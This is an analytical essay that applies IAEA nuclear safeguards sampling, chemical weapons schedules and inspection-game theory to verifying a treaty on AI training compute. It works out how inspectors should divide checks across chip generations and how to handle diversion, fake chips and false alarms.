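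Better algorithms would bring a run below that range fairly soon. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, the rate Scher et al. cite, a run that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 2 × 10^25 in about a year and a half, and about 10^24 in a little over four years. By then a few hundred A100s would be enough, and the oldest chips would be as useful to a violator as any others inspectors had failed to record.

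## How nuclear and chemical inspectors weight what they inspect

Nuclear inspectors have had to divide their effort in this way since the early 1970s. The materials they cover range from plutonium metal, which a state could turn into bomb components in about a week, to natural uranium, which would take months. Their rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, which is the model for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that signs such an agreement places all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts, inspections and monitoring, and must declare nearly all of it. The IAEA is then supposed to concentrate its checks on material that a state could readily make into weapons, and to minimise them for the rest.

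### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The basic unit is the significant quantity. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines it as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The amount allows for losses during processing. A second figure, the timeliness goal, is the time within which inspectors aim to detect a sudden diversion:

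| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into weapon components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

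Highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, and they may be longer in a state where the IAEA has concluded there is no undeclared material.

A kilogram of uranium-235 counts three times as much toward a significant quantity in highly enriched uranium as in low-enriched uranium, and inspectors want to detect its loss twelve times as fast. These factors multiply, so if inspectors visited once per goal period and aimed for the same detection probability each time, a kilogram in highly enriched uranium would receive up to 36 times as many checks a year as a kilogram in low-enriched uranium.

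A timeliness goal for chips should depend on how much computing power a state could divert and where the treaty sets its limit, rather than on the age of the chips. Low-enriched uranium has a longer timeliness goal than plutonium because a state would have to enrich it further before building a bomb, which gives inspectors months to notice. An older chip such as the A100 needs no conversion and can start training as soon as someone connects it, so it is more like a small amount of plutonium than a large amount of low-enriched uranium. By the training-time formula, chips with the same total speed also take equally long to finish a run, whatever their generation.

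The IAEA uses a different weighting, measured in effective kilograms, to cap the number of days inspectors may spend at a plant. Plutonium counts at its full weight, but the weight of uranium enriched to 1 percent or more is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne of uranium enriched to 90 percent therefore counts as 810 effective kilograms, and a tonne enriched to 4 percent as 1.6. For most plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the yearly cap is 30 person-days times the square root of the number of effective kilograms, or 450 person-days if that is higher. A plant with 900 kilograms of plutonium may receive up to 900 person-days of inspection a year, and one with four times as much plutonium may receive up to 1,800. The square root makes sense if a large stock in one place takes less work per kilogram to inspect. Large data centres probably take less work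 per chip to inspect as well.

The H100-equivalent does not square a chip's speed, so a chip that is twice as fast counts twice as much. A treaty could give fast chips extra weight, as the IAEA does for more enriched uranium. The best reason would be that a hidden cluster of new chips needs less power and fewer staff than one of old chips with the same total speed. But that advantage is much smaller than the difference between fuel for a power station and material for a bomb.

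### From a goal quantity to a number of checks

Inspectors sort a declared stock into groups of similar items and draw a random sample from each. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample as follows:

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

Here n is the number of items to check, N the number of items in the group, x the amount of material in each item, M the goal quantity (usually one significant quantity), and β the accepted chance of missing a diversion. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, so β is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1.

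The formula starts from the number of items a diverter must empty to collect the amount M, which is M/x. If inspectors check n of the N items at random, each emptied item goes unchecked with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all of them go unchecked with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^(M/x). Setting this last probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the formula approximates the exact probability of picking at least one defective item. In practice, the IAEA rounds M/x and n up to whole numbers.

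Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. A diverter who wants 8 kilograms has to empty four cans. Inspectors must check 438 cans to have a 90 percent chance of catching this, because 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) is 437.7. A 50 percent chance requires 160 cans, and a 20 percent chance only 55. The formula is a close approximation here, since the exact detection probability with 438 cans is 90.1 percent.

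The sample is large because a few cans are enough for a bomb. If the same amount of plutonium is spread over more and smaller containers, the diverter has to empty more of them. The following stores all contain 800 kilograms, or 100 significant quantities:

| Containers | Plutonium in each | Containers a diverter must empty | Checks for 90 percent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 kg | 1 | 90 |
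| 1,000 | 800 g | 10 | 206 |
| 10,000 | 80 g | 100 | 228 |
| 100,000 | 8 g | 1,000 | 230 |

Between the last two rows, the number of containers grows tenfold and the number of checks by two. When x is small compared with M, β^(x/M) is approximately 1 − (x/M) × ln(1/β), where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula then becomes:

n ≈ (N × x / M) × ln(1/β)

Since N × x is the total amount of material, the sample grows with that total and hardly depends on how many containers hold it. For 90 percent detection, ln(1/β) is 2.3, so inspectors need about 2.3 checks for each significant quantity in the store. If the store held twice as much plutonium, in 20,000 containers of 80 grams, they would need 456 checks. A single chip is tiny compared with any plausible goal quantity, so the formula would give each generation of chips checks in proportion to its total computing power.

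The formula assumes that all items in a group contain the same amount. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that this is generally not quite true of nuclear material. Chips should fit the assumption better, since every H100 of the same version has the same rated speed and a chip can't be partly emptied. A diverter might take half the plutonium from each of eight cans, which inspectors would notice only if they measured the contents. The closest equivalent with chips is removing a few from a server, which inspectors can detect by counting the ones that remain. They would still have to recognise fake chips, just as nuclear inspectors have to recognise dummy fuel assemblies.

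The choice of M affects the workload more than anything else in the formula. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which argued that the IAEA's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. If the group is right, the goal for plutonium should be 1 kilogram, and the store with 10,000 containers would need 1,624 checks instead of 228. An inspectorate with a fixed staff would have to accept a much lower detection probability or do less of its other work. Inspectors under a chip treaty would face the same choice whenever the treaty's limit on training was lowered.

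### How undeclared material changes the inspection of declared material

Inspecting a good sample of the items a state declares proves very little if the declaration is false. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, finds that the early IAEA system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement under which a state reports more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places.

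The change also affected inspections of declared material. If a state has an Additional Protocol in force and the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which it calls the "broader conclusion". It may then inspect some declared facilities less intensively. This is reasonable because low-enriched uranium is much less useful to a state that has no secret plant to enrich it further.

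The argument is weaker for chips, because diverted chips can be used without a secret conversion plant. A state with no hidden data centre could divert chips and then set one up. But if inspectors were confident that there were few undeclared chips, they would not have to worry about a violator adding a small diversion to a large hidden stock. The inspectorate could then use a higher goal quantity and check fewer declared chips of every generation.

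The IAEA used to apply much the same inspection rules to every facility of a given type. It now analyses the technically plausible ways each state could obtain weapons material, without judging whether the state intends to, and gives priority to the most important ones. A chip inspectorate could do the same. It would need to divide its effort differently in a state that bought many A100s before anyone kept records than in one whose stock is nearly all Blackwell.

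### How material leaves the system

Under INFCIRC/153, safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, is too diluted for any relevant nuclear use, or is "practicably irrecoverable". Neither the material's age nor a state's statement that it no longer wants the material is a ground for ending safeguards. If recovery is possible but the state considers it impractical or undesirable for now, the state and the IAEA must consult, and the material remains under safeguards as "retained waste".

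If these rules applied to old chips, a state could remove a chip from its declared inventory once inspectors confirmed that it was beyond repair, for example after shredding. A working A100 in a warehouse would stay in the inventory. So would a broken one that a technician might fix, though it could move to a separate list that inspectors check less often. Old chips would not count as "diluted" just because newer ones made up more of the total. The rule depends on whether the material is still usable, and a new Blackwell cluster doesn't make an A100 less usable.

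A state may also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards. The limit is 1 kilogram for plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with uranium weighted by its enrichment. It is 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and 20 tonnes each for thorium and the most heavily depleted uranium. One kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, but 10 tonnes is a full significant quantity of natural uranium, so the IAEA allows a larger share of a significant quantity to be exempt when the material is further from weapon use. The limits apply to everything exempt in the state at any one time, and safeguards resume if the state processes or stores exempt material together with safeguarded material.

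Both conditions would be useful for old chips. If a treaty exempted every site with fewer than 500 A100s, a state could legally own a hundred such sites and later combine their chips. A national limit would prevent this. A training run of 10^26 operations needs 51,000 A100s to finish in six months, so the national limit would have to be far lower than that. Under the strictest proposed limit on training, even 510 A100s would be too many.

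### The three chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with an industry that has many more sites and products than the nuclear one. It sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A state has to declare plants above certain yearly amounts:

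| Group | Examples | Yearly amount above which a state declares a plant | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 g for most research, medical and pharmaceutical production | Systematic, at all declared facilities; a state may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration threshold, with frequency based on risk |
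| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | Random selection of sites above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Random selection of sites above 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 thresholds count production, processing and consumption, while those for Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals count only production. A plant that makes 20 tonnes of phosgene a year does not have to be on any list, while one that makes a kilogram of sarin does. The system works because Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no commercial use, so thorough checks inconvenience very few companies. The fastest chips, by contrast, are also the ones that companies buy most, and Blackwell alone makes up over half of the computing power in the Nvidia sales data. A chip treaty that treated the newest generation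 like Schedule 1 would therefore apply thorough checks to the industry's main products.

The fourth group has drawn the most criticism. Some of these plants can switch between products quickly, and a few have equipment that could also make nerve agents or their ingredients. The Convention nevertheless delayed their inspection until the fourth year after it entered into force, and in the following years they received few inspections relative to their number. Before the treaty's 2008 review conference, OPCW staff pressed for more inspections of these plants. By the mid-2010s, they accounted for most of the OPCW's industry inspections.

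The delay had practical reasons, since a new organisation could not inspect everything at once and also had stockpiles of chemical weapons to deal with. But it shows how a list made when a treaty is signed can direct attention away from things that are individually less dangerous but much more common. Older chips could easily be neglected in the same way if a treaty covered them in principle but put off inspecting them.

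Under the Convention's random selection, the states with the largest industries receive the least scrutiny per site. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals combined, the Convention limits inspections in any one state to three a year plus 5 percent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 20 declared sites can receive up to four inspections a year, or one for every five sites, while a state with 1,000 can receive at most 20, or one for every 50. A similar limit in a chip treaty would favour the United States and China, the states the treaty would most need to check.

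The lists can also fall behind the weapons. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but the Convention's members added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, after a 2018 attack in Salisbury, England. A treaty that lists chips by model name would probably need a faster way to add new ones.

### What Baker concludes for chips

Baker reviewed verification under three kinds of nuclear treaty: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used verification system for each kind has had no known major failure. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because there were at most a few known attempts at serious violation, and undiscovered violations would not be in the record.

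He concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI training would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. To prepare, engineers need to develop affordable, secure ways to check what chips are doing without revealing the owner's secrets, and states need to set up an initial, incomplete verification system with the legal powers to expand quickly. By his rough calculations, the direct cost of inspections would be similar to or lower than what states already accept for nuclear material.

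These conclusions apply best to new chips. Baker considers rules that inspectors would verify through mechanisms built into cutting-edge chips, and his cost estimate assumes that ordinary chips can't be used to get around the rules. For chips made before a treaty required such mechanisms, inspectors would have to rely more on counting chips and monitoring the data centre from outside the chip, and the cost could be considerably higher.

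His historical argument also bears on what to inspect first, since each of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. An AI inspectorate could similarly begin with the newest chips, where records are best. The danger is that inspections of older chips never follow, or follow only after a scandal, as broader nuclear inspections did with Iraq. It would be safer to require declarations of all generations from the start and phase in only the inspections.

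### Where chips differ from plutonium

A nuclear inspector who finds all of the declared plutonium in its store knows that none of it is in a bomb. Some of it could have left and returned between visits, but a bomb would have used it up. A training run leaves chips intact, so finding every declared chip in its rack doesn't show how the chips were used last month, or whether they spent six months at another site before being brought back. The interval between checks on chips therefore has to be shorter than the longest training run that inspectors are prepared to miss, unless there is some record of how the chips were used in between.

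Chips also wear out, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chip lifetimes, nearly all A100s will have failed after eight or nine years. An undeclared stock of A100s would then be a temporary problem, and an inspectorate could justify spending less on it each year.

The IAEA's significant quantities are the same in its 2022 glossary as in the 2001 edition because the physics of a bomb did not change. The computing power needed for a dangerous model, however, falls as algorithms improve, and Baker notes that a threshold based on computing power would ideally be updated to reflect this. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher et al. cite, a goal quantity of 16,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the hidden run of 10^26 operations, would have to fall to about 600 within three years.

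Over five years, about half of a stock of new A100s would fail, but the computation needed to train an equally capable model would fall by a factor of about 240. The surviving chips could then train roughly 120 times as many such models as the whole stock could at the start. Algorithmic progress may well slow, and developers who want to stay at the frontier will still need more computing power every year. But as long as the danger lies in reaching a fixed capability, better software can make a shrinking stock of old chips more dangerous, and a schedule that frees chips from the treaty's controls at a set age would free them too early.

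## One inspection budget spread over three chip generations

The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number of checks for one store of similar items. A chip inspectorate would have a separate store for each generation, and a violator could choose which one to divert from. Mathematicians have studied such contests, which they call inspection games, since the early 1960s, when the United States arms control agency commissioned some of the first serious work on them. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of a situation in which an inspector verifies that another party keeps to a legal obligation it may have an interest in breaking.

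Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives an example from public transport in Munich. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, and one who doesn't pays a fine if inspected. If inspectors check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, both choices cost the same on average. With a fare of 3 and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in 20 is enough. The same method works for chip generations. Inspectors choose inspection rates at which the other side gains nothing by switching from one option to another.

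### The rules of the game

The following game is an original illustration built from standard parts of this literature. It assumes that all the Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to October 2025 still work and form one declared stock. It excludes undeclared chips.

The inspectorate can make 2,130 checks every six months. For each check, it picks a chip at random from the list, asks to see it, and always notices if it is missing. The violator wants to divert 16,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the hidden run of 10^26 operations, and takes them all from one generation.

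| Generation | Declared chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips the violator must divert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 1.02 million | 0.32 | 50,700 |
| Hopper | 5.92 million | 0.79 (average, including the slow H20) | 20,400 |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 2.53 | 6,300 |

The inspectorate moves first by deciding how many checks each generation gets. The violator then chooses a generation, knowing these numbers but not which chips inspectors will ask for. This order of moves comes from research on security games, in which the defender commits to a patrolling or inspection strategy and the attacker picks a target after observing it (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011). The assumption is cautious but reasonable for a treaty, because member states would probably negotiate the inspection rates and would certainly see the inspectors arrive.

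### Why the sampling rate should follow performance

Suppose a generation has N chips, each with a performance of r H100-equivalents. The inspectorate checks a fraction s of them, called the sampling rate. The goal quantity is M.

The violator has to divert M/r chips, so fast chips let it get away with taking fewer. By the reasoning behind the IAEA's formula, all the diverted chips go unchecked with a probability of about

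(1 − s)^(M/r)

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) uses an expression of the same form for the chance that inspectors of satellites find no hidden nuclear warhead. When s is small, the expression is very close to

e^(−sM/r)

On average, the chips that inspectors ask for will include sM/r diverted ones. If that number is one, inspectors miss the diversion 37 percent of the time, and if it is three, they miss it 5 percent of the time.

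Since M is the same for every generation, the violator does best with the generation where s/r is lowest. Suppose s/r is lower for Blackwell than for Hopper. The inspectorate can then move a few checks from Hopper to Blackwell, which makes the violator's best option a little worse. It can keep improving the result this way until s/r is the same for every generation. The best sampling rate per chip is therefore proportional to the chip's performance:

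s = λ × r

The constant λ follows from the budget. A generation receives s × N checks, which equals λ × r × N, and r × N is simply the generation's total computing power. So if every check costs the same, each generation's share of the checks should equal its share of the computing power. With n checks in all and a total computing power of Q, λ is n/Q, and the detection probability is

1 − e^(−nM/Q)

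Here nM/Q is 2,130 × 16,000 / 11.38 million, or 2.99, so the inspectorate has a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion. A Blackwell chip is about eight times as likely to be checked as an A100, because the violator needs eight times as many A100s.

Avenhaus reports a similar result from arms control research, that inspectors should put more effort into the groups of items where a violation benefits the violator more. A diverted Blackwell chip brings the violator closer to its goal than a diverted A100 does.

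The approximations in the IAEA's formula make little difference to the number of checks. Krieger and Burr found that an exact calculation never requires more checks than the formula and, in the cases relevant to nuclear safeguards, requires at most three fewer.

### Three policies with 2,130 checks

The same budget gives very different results under the three policies:

| Policy | Checks on Ampere / Hopper / Blackwell | Detection if the violator uses Ampere | Hopper | Blackwell |
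|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to computing power | 60 / 870 / 1,200 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Equal effort per chip | 230 / 1,330 / 570 | over 99.9% | 99% | 76% |
| Newest only | 0 / 0 / 2,130 | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |

Equal effort per chip works well for two of the three generations, but the violator would choose the third, Blackwell. To reach a 95 percent chance of detection there with equal effort, the inspectorate would need about 4,480 checks instead of 2,130. The extra checks would go mostly to Hopper chips, where detection was already almost certain.

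The newest-only policy raises detection on Blackwell by less than five percentage points and gives up detection on Hopper and Ampere. A newest-first policy would have the same result, because the budget of 2,130 checks would run out long before inspectors had covered all 2.5 million Blackwell chips. A compromise that gave 90 percent of the checks to Blackwell and divided the rest between Hopper and Ampere by computing power would catch a diversion of older chips only half the time.

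Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, warn that attackers can exploit predictable allocations of police officers, canine units or checkpoints. They cite Los Angeles International Airport, which has used game theory to randomise its security. Inspecting the newest chips first is predictable in the same way, because a state knows in advance which of its chips inspectors won't ask to see.

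How much these differences matter depends on what a state stands to gain. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a state that commits a violation loses b if inspectors catch it and gains d if they don't. It complies if the chance that inspectors miss a violation is below 1/(1 + d/b). With a 5 percent chance of a miss, the inspectorate deters any state that would gain less than 19 times what it would lose if caught. Under equal effort per chip, a violator using Blackwell chips has a 24 percent chance of escaping detection, and the factor falls to about 3. Under the newest-only policy, any gain makes a violation worthwhile. Nobody can measure d or b for a real government, and a state that expected advanced AI to settle a military rivalry might accept a very high chance of being caught.

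Shavit assumes that one inspector can do a thousand checks a year, so a budget of 2,130 checks every six months would require only four or five inspectors. But the number of checks needed is inversely proportional to the goal quantity. A run of 10^24 operations needs only 160 H100-equivalents, and inspectors with the same budget would detect a diversion of that size 3 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, they would need 213,000 checks every six months, which would take more than 400 people. Choosing different generations to inspect would not change that number much.

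### Diverting from several generations at once

A violator could also mix generations, for example by diverting 8,000 H100-equivalents of Blackwell chips and 8,000 of Hopper. If inspectors allocate checks in proportion to computing power, mixing does not change the 95 percent risk of detection, because each diverted H100-equivalent adds the same amount to the expected number of missing chips that inspectors ask to see, whatever its generation.

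If inspectors spend equal effort on each chip, using half Hopper and half Blackwell chips would raise the violator's risk of detection from 76 to 95 percent, so it would stay with Blackwell alone. Under the newest-only policy, it would leave the Blackwell chips where they are.

The violator's share of the world's chips doesn't matter either, provided it owns enough for the run. A state with a tenth of the world's chips has to divert ten times as large a share of its own as a state that owned them all, but it faces only a tenth of the checks.

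### How long the chips are missing

In the game so far, diverted chips stay away for the whole six months. A state might prefer a longer run with fewer chips. With 8,000 H100-equivalents it would need a year, during which inspectors would make 4,260 checks instead of 2,130. Half as many missing chips and twice as many checks give the same detection probability. A three-month run with 32,000 H100-equivalents also gives the same probability. The total number of operations in the run determines the risk of detection, as long as inspectors make their checks at a steady pace.

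A steady pace is therefore part of the policy, since a state could otherwise use its chips elsewhere between two rounds of checks.

The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an early version of this problem, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes. The inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the other side, which can count the visits, violates in at most one period. The paper extends the game to repeated violations, such as diverting nuclear material in portions until there is enough for a bomb. A chip inspectorate has the same problem if a treaty gives it a yearly quota of visits, because once a state has counted the last visit, it knows no inspector will come until the new year. Random checks with no fixed quota for any one state avoid this.

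### The slow chips inside Hopper

The sampling formula assumes that all items in a group are alike, but about a quarter of the Hopper chips are the much slower H20s. If inspectors spread their 870 Hopper checks evenly over all Hopper chips, about 220 go to H20s, which a violator would probably not divert. The violator would take 16,000 H100s instead of a random mixture, and the detection probability would fall from 95 to 90 percent.

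Jaech and Donoho studied this kind of problem for nuclear material and worked out how to adjust the sample when items in a group differ in weight. With chips it is easier, because the model name shows which ones are slow. The inspectorate can treat the H20 as a group of its own:

| Group | Checks | Chips in the group for each check |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 42 | 36,000 |
| A100, A800 | 60 | 17,000 |
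| H100, H200, H800 | 828 | 5,300 |
| B200, B300 | 1,200 | 2,100 |

This restores 95 percent for every group without adding any checks. A treaty therefore gets more out of the same inspectors if it sorts chips by speed rather than by generation. The groups don't have to be perfect, but a fast chip should never share a group with many slow ones.

### Usable performance instead of peak performance

A violator cares about chips' usable performance, which may differ from their peak rates. The same rule applies with usable performance in place of r, but the inspectorate may not know the correct values.

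Suppose a Blackwell chip is 1.5 times as useful for training as its peak rate suggests (an invented factor), perhaps because of its memory and faster connections. The violator then needs about 4,200 of them instead of 6,300. If the inspectorate keeps dividing its checks by peak rates, detection on Blackwell falls from 95 to 86 percent. If it learns the true figure and moves checks from the older chips to Blackwell, detection is 90 percent for all generations. It would take more checks to get back to 95 percent, because the same declared stock is now more dangerous.

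An error in the other direction does less damage. If A100s are half as useful as their rating implies, because developers cannot use them for 8-bit floating-point training, the violator needs twice as many. Sixty checks would then catch a diversion of A100s more than 99 percent of the time, and the inspectorate would have done about 30 more checks than it needed, out of 2,130.

The number format affects the goal quantity more than it affects the shares. With 8-bit training, the violator needs only half as many H100s or Blackwell chips. Detection for those chips then drops to 78 percent, and moving Ampere's spare checks to them raises it by less than one percentage point. An inspectorate unsure which format a violator would use should probably plan for the smaller number of chips and roughly double its budget.

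### Checks that cost different amounts

Newer chips often come in larger units. The arithmetic here assumes that Blackwell chips sit in racks of 72 and older chips in servers of 8, and that inspecting one chip takes an hour in a rack and half an hour in a server. Real data centres differ from these figures.

The best sampling rates keep the same proportions even though each Blackwell check takes so much time, with a Blackwell chip eight times as likely to be checked as an A100. The argument for equal s/r doesn't depend on how long a check takes. Inspection time doesn't burden the violator, who would simply move to Blackwell if the inspectorate shifted checks away from it to save hours. With the same number of working hours as before, the inspectorate can carry out 38 checks on Ampere, 556 on Hopper and 768 on Blackwell. Blackwell takes up 72 percent of the time instead of 56 percent, and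 the chance of detection falls to 85 percent for every generation. Getting back to 95 percent would take about 56 percent more hours.

It might seem wasteful to open a rack and inspect only one of its 72 chips. *Two-Stage Acceptance Sampling by Attributes* (1952) describes a similar problem in inspecting dried fruit and nuts. Finding and opening a box costs many times as much as inspecting one item, which is a reason to check as many items as possible from as few boxes as possible. But the paper also notes that the bad items may be unevenly spread over the boxes.

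A violator can choose how to spread the chips it takes across racks. If it removes one chip from each of 6,300 racks, about one rack in six is incomplete, and inspectors who read every serial number in 16 racks have a better than 95 percent chance of noticing. A sensible violator would therefore take about the same number of chips as 88 whole racks. Inspectors who open 1,200 of the 35,000 racks then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, whether they read one serial number per rack or all 72. Reading every serial number in a rack is worth a few extra minutes because it rules out the scattered diversion, but inspectors still need to open many racks.

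### Chips clustered at sites

The same problem is worse with whole data centres, because travel costs more than opening a rack. Suppose the declared stock sits in 500 equal sites with 22,800 H100-equivalents each, which is also an illustrative figure. To save on travel, the inspectorate visits 50 sites and makes about 43 checks at each. The chance of detection would still be 95 percent if the violator took a few chips from every site, but it could instead take all 16,000 H100-equivalents from one. Inspectors at that site would find 70 percent of its stock missing, but they would have only a one in ten chance of visiting it, so the chance of detection would fall to 10 percent.

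Any site with at least 16,000 H100-equivalents can supply the whole diversion, so every such site should have the same chance of a visit, rather than a chance proportional to its computing power. At a site with 200,000, only 8 percent of the computing power would be missing, but inspectors making 43 checks would still detect this 97 percent of the time. Chip generation matters only for choosing which chips to check once inspectors arrive.

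Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's actual power draw with what its declared chips should use, to gain confidence that it has no undeclared chips. The comparison would also help detect the concentrated diversion, because a site that had lost 70 percent of its chips would draw far too little power unless the owner installed something else to use the electricity. If the violator instead spread the diversion over all 500 sites, each would lose only 0.14 percent of its computing power, too little to show on a meter. Random checks work well against a diversion spread this way.

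Another way to save on travel is to have owners send the chosen chips to a neutral site, as Shavit proposes. But diverted chips are still intact, so a violator can return them when asked. Inspectors can expect to request only about three of the thousands it has diverted. If it has a week to respond, it can fetch those three from the hidden cluster and send them in, losing very little training time. An inspectorate that relies on transport would have to set a deadline shorter than that trip, or have someone at the data centre remove each chip from its rack as soon as the serial number is known. Visits in which inspectors name the serial numbers only after they arrive are slower, but they leave no time to fetch diverted chips.

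### Swapped and faked chips

A violator could fill the slot of a missing chip with a broken chip, a cheaper model with a copied label or an empty casing. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, nuclear inspectors rely heavily on simple methods, such as counting, measuring items with a tape and tipping cans to test their weight. They use sensors to find subtler violations, such as dummy items. Scher and Thiergart recommend counting chips and using unique identifiers to confirm that the right ones are present. Wasil and colleagues add a check that a site uses only approved models.

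If a check reveals a fake only with probability p, the inspectorate needs 1/p times as many checks for the same result. When p is the same for all generations, each generation's share of the checks doesn't change. If p is 80 percent for all of them and the number of checks stays the same, the chance of detection falls from 95 to 91 percent.

Fakes are probably harder to recognise among older chips. Scher and Thiergart expect checks for tampering to be easy if the chips were tamper-evident from the start, but many older chips were not designed for such checks. Suppose inspectors recognise every fake Blackwell chip but only half of the fake Ampere and Hopper chips. The best division is then about 80 checks for Ampere, 1,210 for Hopper and 840 for Blackwell, which gives an 88 percent chance of detection in each generation. The two older generations receive 61 percent of the checks instead of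 44 percent.

Inspectors should not concentrate on the chips where a check reveals the most. An hour spent on an old chip achieves less, but a violator would choose old chips for that reason. This reasoning fails only if inspectors have almost no chance of recognising a fake. More checks would then be useless, and the treaty would need to handle those chips another way, such as by sealing them or taking them out of service.

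### False alarms

The analysis so far assumes that an honest state never fails a check. Avenhaus and Canty (1996) explain in *Attributes Sampling* that this is the usual assumption when inspectors look for obvious differences between a declaration and what they find. When measurements are uncertain, inspectors need other methods that allow for false alarms.

With chips, false alarms would come mostly from bad records. A technician might move a server or return a failed chip to the manufacturer and forget to report it. If one check in 1,000 fails for such a reason, a six-month round of 2,130 checks would produce about two false alarms on average, and only 12 percent of honest rounds would have none. A real diversion would add about three more failed checks, so it would be hard to distinguish from recording errors. If the inspectorate made an accusation only after six or more failures, it would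 make a false accusation in about 2 percent of honest rounds, but it would catch a violator only 40 percent of the time.

Investigating every failure is much better, by asking for the chip, its remains or a dated repair record. Inspectors can easily handle two or three investigations every six months. The deadline for a response still has to be short, because a violator asked about three missing chips can bring three back.

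Older generations would cause more false alarms. If chips last five years on average, as Epoch AI assumes, about 11 percent of the A100s sold since 2022 would have failed by October 2025. If owners had left those chips on their lists, the 60 Ampere checks alone would turn up six or seven dead or discarded chips, twice the number of discrepancies that a real diversion of A100s would produce. Owners could prevent this by updating their lists before inspections begin. Checking fewer Ampere chips would also reduce false alarms, but it would make real diversions easier to miss.

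False alarms can also tempt inspectors to stop inspecting. If an inspectorate expects every state to comply, inspections bring it only trouble over false alarms. But if it stops inspecting, states are tempted to violate. Avenhaus shows that a state in this situation violates with positive probability. This problem disappears if the inspectorate can commit to a sufficiently strict procedure and credibly announce it before the state decides whether to violate. A chip treaty could make this commitment by writing the sampling rate for each group of chips into its public rules and keeping only the choice of serial numbers secret.

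### When inspectors can drop a generation

Sixty checks on Ampere may look like a distraction for an inspectorate that makes 2,130. To see when it could drop them, suppose it leaves a total of q H100-equivalents unchecked and spreads all its checks over the rest. The violator takes the unchecked chips first, at no risk, and then needs only M − q from the chips that inspectors check. The number of missing chips that inspectors should expect to ask for is now

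n × (M − q) / (Q − q)

Leaving chips out concentrates the checks on a smaller stock, which helps a little, but it also reduces the amount the violator has to take from that stock. As long as the total stock is larger than the goal quantity, the second effect is always stronger. When q is small, the expected number falls by roughly the fraction q/M, so the unchecked total matters in comparison with the goal quantity, and its share of the whole stock is almost irrelevant. For a goal of 16,000 H100-equivalents the results are:

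| Unchecked computing power | The same in A100s | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 3,200 | 94% |
| 4,000 H100-equivalents | 12,700 | 89% |
| 8,000 H100-equivalents | 25,400 | 78% |
| 16,000 H100-equivalents or more | 50,700 or more | 0% |

An inspectorate that requires at least 90 percent can leave at most about 3,700 H100-equivalents unchecked, or 23 percent of the goal quantity. This limit covers all unchecked chips combined, including exemptions for universities and small companies, so several small gaps can together exceed it.

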